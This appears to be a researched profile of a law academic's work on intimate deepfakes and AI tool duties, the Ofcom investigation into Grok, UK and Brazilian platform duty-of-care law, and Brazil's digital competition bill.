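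Better wording will not achieve much without enforcement. The Swift images spread on X even though, according to MediaLaws' *Deepfake cyberbullying, social media platform policies, and regulatory responses*, the platform deals with AI-generated intimate images under a 2021 policy against non-consensual nudity.

### Duties for the makers of AI tools

As a second remedy, Kira wants the law to require developers and distributors of generative AI to stop their tools from producing intimate deepfakes. Tools open to the public would need enforceable moderation systems at least as thorough as those of the big social networks. She notes that in 2024 OpenAI's usage policy contained only a general instruction to respect privacy and obey the law, with no details of enforcement. The EU's AI Act requires labels on deepfakes, which may help against political deception but does little for the victim of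 a sexual image.

She concedes that it is unclear who should be responsible for moderation when people can download an open-source model and run it on their own computers without the developer's knowledge. Her answer, that governments should build up expertise, does not settle this. She also concedes that detection software may lead to an arms race with people who try to evade it, but she thinks the harm is serious enough to justify a legal duty. A duty would not stop a determined person with the right software, but it could still reduce the abuse considerably if most abusers use convenient apps and websites.

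### Grok and the limits of the Act

Kira wrote in 2024 that the Online Safety Act "likely" did not cover generative AI tools. The first major test came in January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Users could ask Grok's account on X for such an image and share the result there. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people.

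Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. The Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it generally does not cover images the chatbot creates without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service.

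Kira was therefore largely right. A fake could fall under X's duties if a user posted it there, but under none of the Act's duties on illegal content if he made it in a private chat and kept it on his phone. The Act requires age checks for pornographic images, which protect children from seeing the picture but do not protect the woman in it. Ofcom had already fined an AI "nudification" site, which makes clothed people appear naked, for lacking robust age checks.

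The X investigation also shows how slow the process can be. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), last updated on 14 October, the case was still open after nine months, without even a provisional decision. Ofcom had found that accounts without age verification could still access some pornography on X, and X fixed the problem. Ofcom then dropped the questions about children's access, without making findings, to concentrate on X's duties on illegal content.

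Parliament has meanwhile closed part of the gap through criminal law. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, as the government's *Data Use and Access Act 2025 plans for commencement* records. Two ministers confirmed in the *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) that the government intended to make these priority offences under the Online Safety Act.

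The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, comes closer to Kira's second remedy. It criminalises making, adapting or supplying nudification tools, according to the government's factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Platforms must also take down non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a report. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

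A ban on nudification tools punishes people who supply them, whereas Kira wanted continuing duties for all publicly available tools that can make these images. The new Act allows for something similar by letting the technology secretary bring unregulated chatbots under the Online Safety Act and require their providers to reduce the risks from illegal AI-generated content. But this power places no duties on providers until the minister makes regulations.

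Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted to go further. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), published on 14 September, describes harms including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls. The committee found that developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that the law did not target those who create the systems. It called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator, with a ban on the most dangerous uses and risk-based rules for others.

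## Sussex and São Paulo, 2024 to 2026: platform duties and digital competition

At Sussex, Kira also runs a research project on what platforms owe their users. She works on it with Phoebe Li of Sussex and Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at Insper. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, funds the project with support from a government science fund. According to the University of Sussex's *Duty of care and platform regulation*, the project studies the "duty of care" in the Online Safety Act and in a Brazilian bill, and aims to inform policy in both countries.

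### Duties of care and liability for posts

A duty of care obliges platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to users. Suppose a fraudster advertises a fake investment on a social network and a pensioner loses her savings. If the law instead makes platforms liable for single posts, she sues over that advertisement, and a court decides whether the network must compensate her. Under a duty of care, a regulator examines how the network checks its advertisers and handles complaints. A network with a bad system can therefore break the duty before anyone loses money, while one fraud getting through a good system does not break it.

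Until 2025 Brazil regulated platforms mainly through liability. Article 19 of the Marco Civil made a platform liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. Copyright had its own rules, and a platform could be liable for intimate images published without consent if it ignored a notice to remove them. In *Marco Civil da Internet artigo 19 e nova regulacao das plataformas digitais* (March 2023), Kira and Coutinho called for a technical debate on a duty of care that would make sense in Brazilian law.

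Bill No. 2630/2020, often called the "Fake News Bill", came close to creating one. The Senate's 2020 version dealt mostly with transparency, fake accounts and mass messaging. *Dever de cuidado e plataformas de internet no Brasil* (Costa, Brito Cruz and colleagues, 2025), the project's second brief, attributes this caution to the prospect that any public body supervising content rules would come under the influence of President Bolsonaro's government. In 2021 Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure to restrict what platforms could remove.

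After Jair Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in Brasília on 8 January 2023, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's new government wanted stronger rules. A Chamber version of the bill would have required platforms to act against listed crimes, such as terrorism and violence against women, and to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers from how the service itself works, including its recommendation algorithms. Penalties would have depended on a platform's overall efforts. However, the text did not settle who would supervise the platforms. The bill nearly reached a vote in May 2023, but the Chamber's president shelved it in 2024.

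### The São Paulo workshop

In November 2024 the project brought together 28 experts from government, business, universities and civil society in São Paulo. *Duty of care and regulation of digital platforms* (Brito Cruz, Kira and Hartmann, 2025), published in January, describes the discussion without attributing opinions to individuals, because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule. Francisco Brito Cruz co-founded InternetLab.

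The experts cited São Paulo's recent mayoral election as an example of the limits of court orders. Judges had repeatedly ordered the removal of profiles belonging to Pablo Marçal, an influencer and candidate, but his third profile gained nearly a million followers in two hours.

There was agreement that Brazil needed to update the Marco Civil or pass a new law to deal with systemic risks. There was also agreement that duties should vary with a platform's size, type and the risks it poses, because uniform rules could hurt small competitors, and that any supervisor should have technical expertise and be independent of both the government and the companies.

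The experts disagreed about what a duty of care would be in Brazilian law. Some saw it as a basis for compensating victims, others as a set of obligations that a regulator would enforce. Some also wanted a new regulator, while others thought that courts and existing authorities could do much of the work using consumer law and the Civil Code. One participant feared that a new body would duplicate what courts already do. Brito Cruz and colleagues reply that this confuses compensation, which is a matter for courts, with supervising a company's systems.

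### What the Supreme Court decided

The Supreme Federal Court was about to rule on Article 19 when the experts met. It had two cases before it, one about a fake Facebook profile and the other about a group created to insult a teacher on Orkut, Google's former social network. In June 2025 the Court held that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional, because requiring a court order no longer protected fundamental rights in every situation. Three justices would have kept the article as it was.

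Costa and colleagues set out the new rules, which depend on the content and the service.

| Content or service | When the platform can be liable |
|---|---|
| Defamation and other crimes against honour | After it disobeys a court order |
| Private messages, e-mail and closed online meetings | After it disobeys a court order |
| Most other illegal content, and fake accounts | After it receives a notice and fails to act |
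| Paid advertisements, boosted posts and bot networks | Without any notice, unless it shows that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Mass circulation of listed serious crimes | When it fails systemically to prevent or remove such content |

Election content follows separate rules. The duty of care, in the last row of the table, applies to a list of content that includes attacks on democracy, terrorism, encouraging suicide, incitement to discrimination, crimes against women, child sexual abuse and human trafficking. One illegal post is not enough to show a systemic failure. The Court also told platforms to publish annual transparency reports, let users appeal against moderation decisions and keep a legal representative in Brazil.

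The justices could not agree on who should supervise all this. Their suggestions included the telecommunications agency, the data protection authority, the prosecutor-general and self-regulation. Costa and colleagues consider this the ruling's main gap and say Congress must fill it.

### The second brief's recommendations

The August 2025 brief reviews 58 works of legal scholarship to find where Brazilian law already imposes duties of care. It distinguishes duties of process, which require someone to act diligently, from duties of result, which require them to avoid causing harm. For example, a steelmaker that buys charcoal must check that the wood came from a legal source, or it can be liable for illegal logging even though it cut down no trees. The survey became the basis of a journal article by Hartmann, Costa and colleagues in *Platform Duty of Care after the Supreme Court Ruling*.

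Costa and colleagues want Brazil to add duties of process to the liability rules it already has. They make six recommendations, two for each branch of the state. The government should propose a law with a clear duty of care and a competent regulator, and should improve the exchange of information between bodies such as CADE and the data protection authority. Congress should write specific obligations instead of vague principles, and guarantee the regulator's independence. Courts should apply the Supreme Court's ruling consistently and work with the other two branches.

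The government has since acted without waiting for Congress to pass a general law. In May 2026 it issued two decrees, in force since 20 July, that carry out parts of the ruling. TozziniFreire's *New Decrees on the Liability of Digital Platforms in Brazil* (2026) lists a permanent channel for reporting illegal content among the new duties. Platforms must also manage systemic risks, according to the law firm Demarest. The data protection authority has begun to implement the rules and opened a consultation on further ones.

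This gives Brazil a supervisor, as the brief recommended, but on a weaker basis than it proposed. A later president can revoke a decree, and members of Bolsonaro's Liberal Party have already filed 26 requests in Congress to block the two May decrees.

### The risk to lawful speech

Critics often object that such duties encourage platforms to remove too much, because a platform may have to pay for leaving an illegal post online but usually loses little by deleting a lawful one. Some of the workshop's participants feared that a vague duty would make this worse. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that the duty of care in Bill No. 2630/2020 could be read as requiring platforms to monitor everything their users post. It preferred the bill's rules on systemic risk. In an article published by APC, an international network of civil society groups, the Brazilian organisation Nupef worried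 that companies would gain the power to decide what people may publish.

The project's answer is to make the duties precise and judge companies on their systems. If the law specifies the risks a platform must assess and the procedures it must have, a company can comply without deleting every doubtful post. EFF wanted something close to this, so the two sides disagree more about the name than the substance.

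The answer fits the project's proposal better than Brazil's current rules. Under the Supreme Court's notice rule, each complaint concerns one post, and deleting it is the company's safest response. A duty of process still leaves some pressure to delete, because a company may remove more posts to show that it is diligent. Much would depend on whether the regulator also checks for wrongful removals.

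### Evidence to public bodies

In January 2025 Kira and Hartmann spoke at a public hearing held by Brazil's Attorney General's Office on platforms' moderation policies. In her five minutes, Kira spoke about the effects of these policies on women and girls and about what Brazil could learn from the Online Safety Act.

On 9 September she gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee about new measures Ofcom had proposed, including crisis protocols and changes to recommendation systems to stop illegal content from going viral. Stanley (2025), in *Sussex Law Academic Invited to give Evidence at House of Lords*, reports that Kira wanted to "look beyond the binary of keeping up or taking down content" and regulate amplification. For example, a platform might leave a post online but stop recommending it to strangers. This partly addresses the worry about over-removal,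 but users may not notice that a platform has reduced their reach, which makes the decision harder to challenge.

The invitation followed written evidence that Kira, Li and two other Sussex colleagues had sent to a House of Commons committee in December 2024. The evidence covered gaps in the law on recommendation systems and the need for an emergency mechanism.

### Outside bodies in content moderation

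Kira's sole-authored article *Regulatory intermediaries in content moderation* (2025) examines the related problem of how people outside both the state and the companies can take part in moderation. She compares two models on their independence and on their credibility, meaning whether they can do the job the law gives them.

The first model comes from the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified body outside the courts. A user whose post Facebook deletes can choose among several of these bodies. They must be financially independent of the platforms, and Kira expects competition between them to improve their service. But platforms do not have to follow their decisions. Each EU country also certifies its own bodies, so similar cases may end differently.

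The second is the role that Bill No. 2630/2020 would have given to the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br). The committee has 21 members: nine from government, eleven elected by business, civil society and the scientific community, and one internet expert. Under the bill, it would have issued guidelines for platforms' codes of conduct, approved the codes and analysed reports on systemic risks.

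Kira thinks CGI.br has the expertise, because it has dealt with internet governance since 1995. However, its members are unpaid volunteers with other jobs, and the president can change its composition by decree. She concludes that it would need more money and power to do what the bill asked.

The comparison has limits, because the European bodies hear appeals about individual decisions, while CGI.br would have helped write and monitor the rules. A country could have both kinds of body. Still, her point about decrees is relevant to the platform rules of 2026.

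### The digital competition bill

In September 2025 Lula's government sent Bill No. 4675/2025 to Congress, which would let CADE set special obligations for the largest technology companies. Kira defended the bill that year in *Brazil's Fair Digital Competition Bill Offers an Alternative to Regulating Big Tech*, an article for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition and business power.

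The bill responds to the weaknesses Kira and Coutinho had found in CADE's older cases and to the slowness of enforcement. Kira notes that the Google Shopping investigation took more than five years.

As the government introduced it, the bill creates a digital markets unit inside CADE. The unit investigates a company and proposes to designate it as "systemically relevant", and CADE's tribunal decides. The company's group must have annual revenue above 50 billion reais worldwide (about $9 billion) or above 5 billion reais in Brazil. Designation also depends on qualitative criteria about the sources of the company's power, such as control of important data. After designating a company, CADE chooses which special obligations to impose on it.

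The Chamber passed an amended text on 3 December 2026. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, the unit now checks revenue first and examines the other criteria only for groups above one of the thresholds. The group must also control access to a digital ecosystem or how it works, and have all six traits listed below.

Take an invented company, Feira, which runs an online marketplace and earns 60 billion reais worldwide but only 3 billion in Brazil. It passes the revenue test because either figure is enough. CADE's unit then checks the six traits:

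- Feira serves both shops and shoppers, so it operates in a market with more than one side.
- It has substantial market power that comes from network effects, because shoppers attract shops and shops attract shoppers.
- It also owns a payment service and a delivery company.
- Thousands of small shops depend on it to reach customers.
- It combines data on what people buy with data on how they pay.
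- It faces no effective competition, and new rivals find it hard to enter the market.

The tribunal designates Feira. If CADE then finds that Feira places its own products above those of other shops, CADE could prohibit this, make Feira disclose how its ranking works, and require a tool that lets shops take their data to another marketplace. It might impose no duties on the delivery company if that business causes no problem. If Feira had a strong rival that shops could easily switch to, it would lack the sixth trait and CADE could not designate it.

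Under the EU's DMA, the European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough financially and one of its main services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. If Feira were a European marketplace above these thresholds, it would have to follow the DMA's fixed list of duties, whether or not it had favoured its own products. Kira calls this designation automatic, which is slightly too strong, because a company can contest the presumption and the Commission can also designate smaller services after an investigation.

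She places the Brazilian bill closer to British and German law, but Machado da Costa (2026), in *Cade digital*, a column in the magazine *Veja*, described the Chamber as trying to import a European model. The bill shares several aims with the DMA, including limits on self-preferencing and easier movement of data, but it uses a different method to choose companies and duties. This method fits each company better, but it also gives companies more to dispute, especially now that CADE must prove all six traits.

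### Would the bill help Brazil compete?

Kira argues that Brazil can control large platforms and still compete abroad. In her view, the dominant ecosystems leave too little room for local companies, so dispersing the power of those ecosystems in Brazil would help Brazilian businesses innovate and grow. She cites a Finance Ministry report from October 2024, which found that Brazil's digital companies were strong by national standards but modest by global ones.

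The argument is plausible, particularly for small businesses that depend on one platform to reach customers. But the article gives no example of a country where such rules produced companies that succeeded abroad. Brazilian start-ups may also stay small for other reasons, such as expensive credit.

Kira discloses at the end of the article that she had worked as a consultant for the Finance Ministry on competition in digital markets. The bill builds on the ministry's report, which gives readers reason not to treat her as a detached observer. She does not say there whether she worked on the report or the bill, and she states that the opinions are her own.

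Opponents say the bill will discourage innovation and investment and raise costs for consumers. Fleck and Martins (2026) report in *Will Brazil Approve Digital Markets Bill Before New Congress Takes Office?* that some of this criticism comes from the industry. Google commissioned a think tank to study the DMA's effects, and a trade association with technology executives on its board paid for articles in the Brazilian press. João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policy, answers that the bill removes barriers that platforms have created, for example in app stores. Mozilla also argues that competition rules usually encourage innovation, though its Firefox browser would probably benefit from them.

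A better argument against the bill is that CADE can already get results under existing law, as its settlements with Apple and Google show. Apple agreed in December 2025 to allow rival app stores on iPhones in Brazil, but the settlement came three years after the original complaint. At a hearing reported in Câmara dos Deputados' *Debatedores pedem mudanças em projeto que regula mercados digitais*, CADE's interim president, Diogo Thomson de Andrade, described how hard it is to negotiate with companies that have so much money and can take the authority to court. Other speakers asked the Senate to clarify which obligations CADE could impose and when.

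Critics also fear American retaliation. The United States imposed tariffs on Brazil in 2025, after President Donald Trump accused the country of censoring social media accounts. *Brazil's Big Tech Bill Awaits House Vote* (Mann, 2026) reported growing US trade pressure two days before the Chamber voted. The bill applies to companies of any nationality, but those most likely to qualify include Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. In her article, Kira mentions the trade tensions only to say that they did not prompt the bill, and she does not estimate what retaliation might cost.

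The bill is now in the Senate. Its rapporteur in the Chamber, Aliel Machado, wanted Congress to approve it in 2026, because the Liberal Party will be the largest party in both houses from February.

### Posts in 2026

Kira's main post is still at Sussex, where she teaches public law, internet law, the governance of the digital economy, and law, technology and innovation. In May 2026 Insper still listed her part-time post there and her affiliation with the UCL lab. She was also an adjunct professor at Sciences Po's Paris School of International Affairs and a research associate of a USP group that studies law and public policy.
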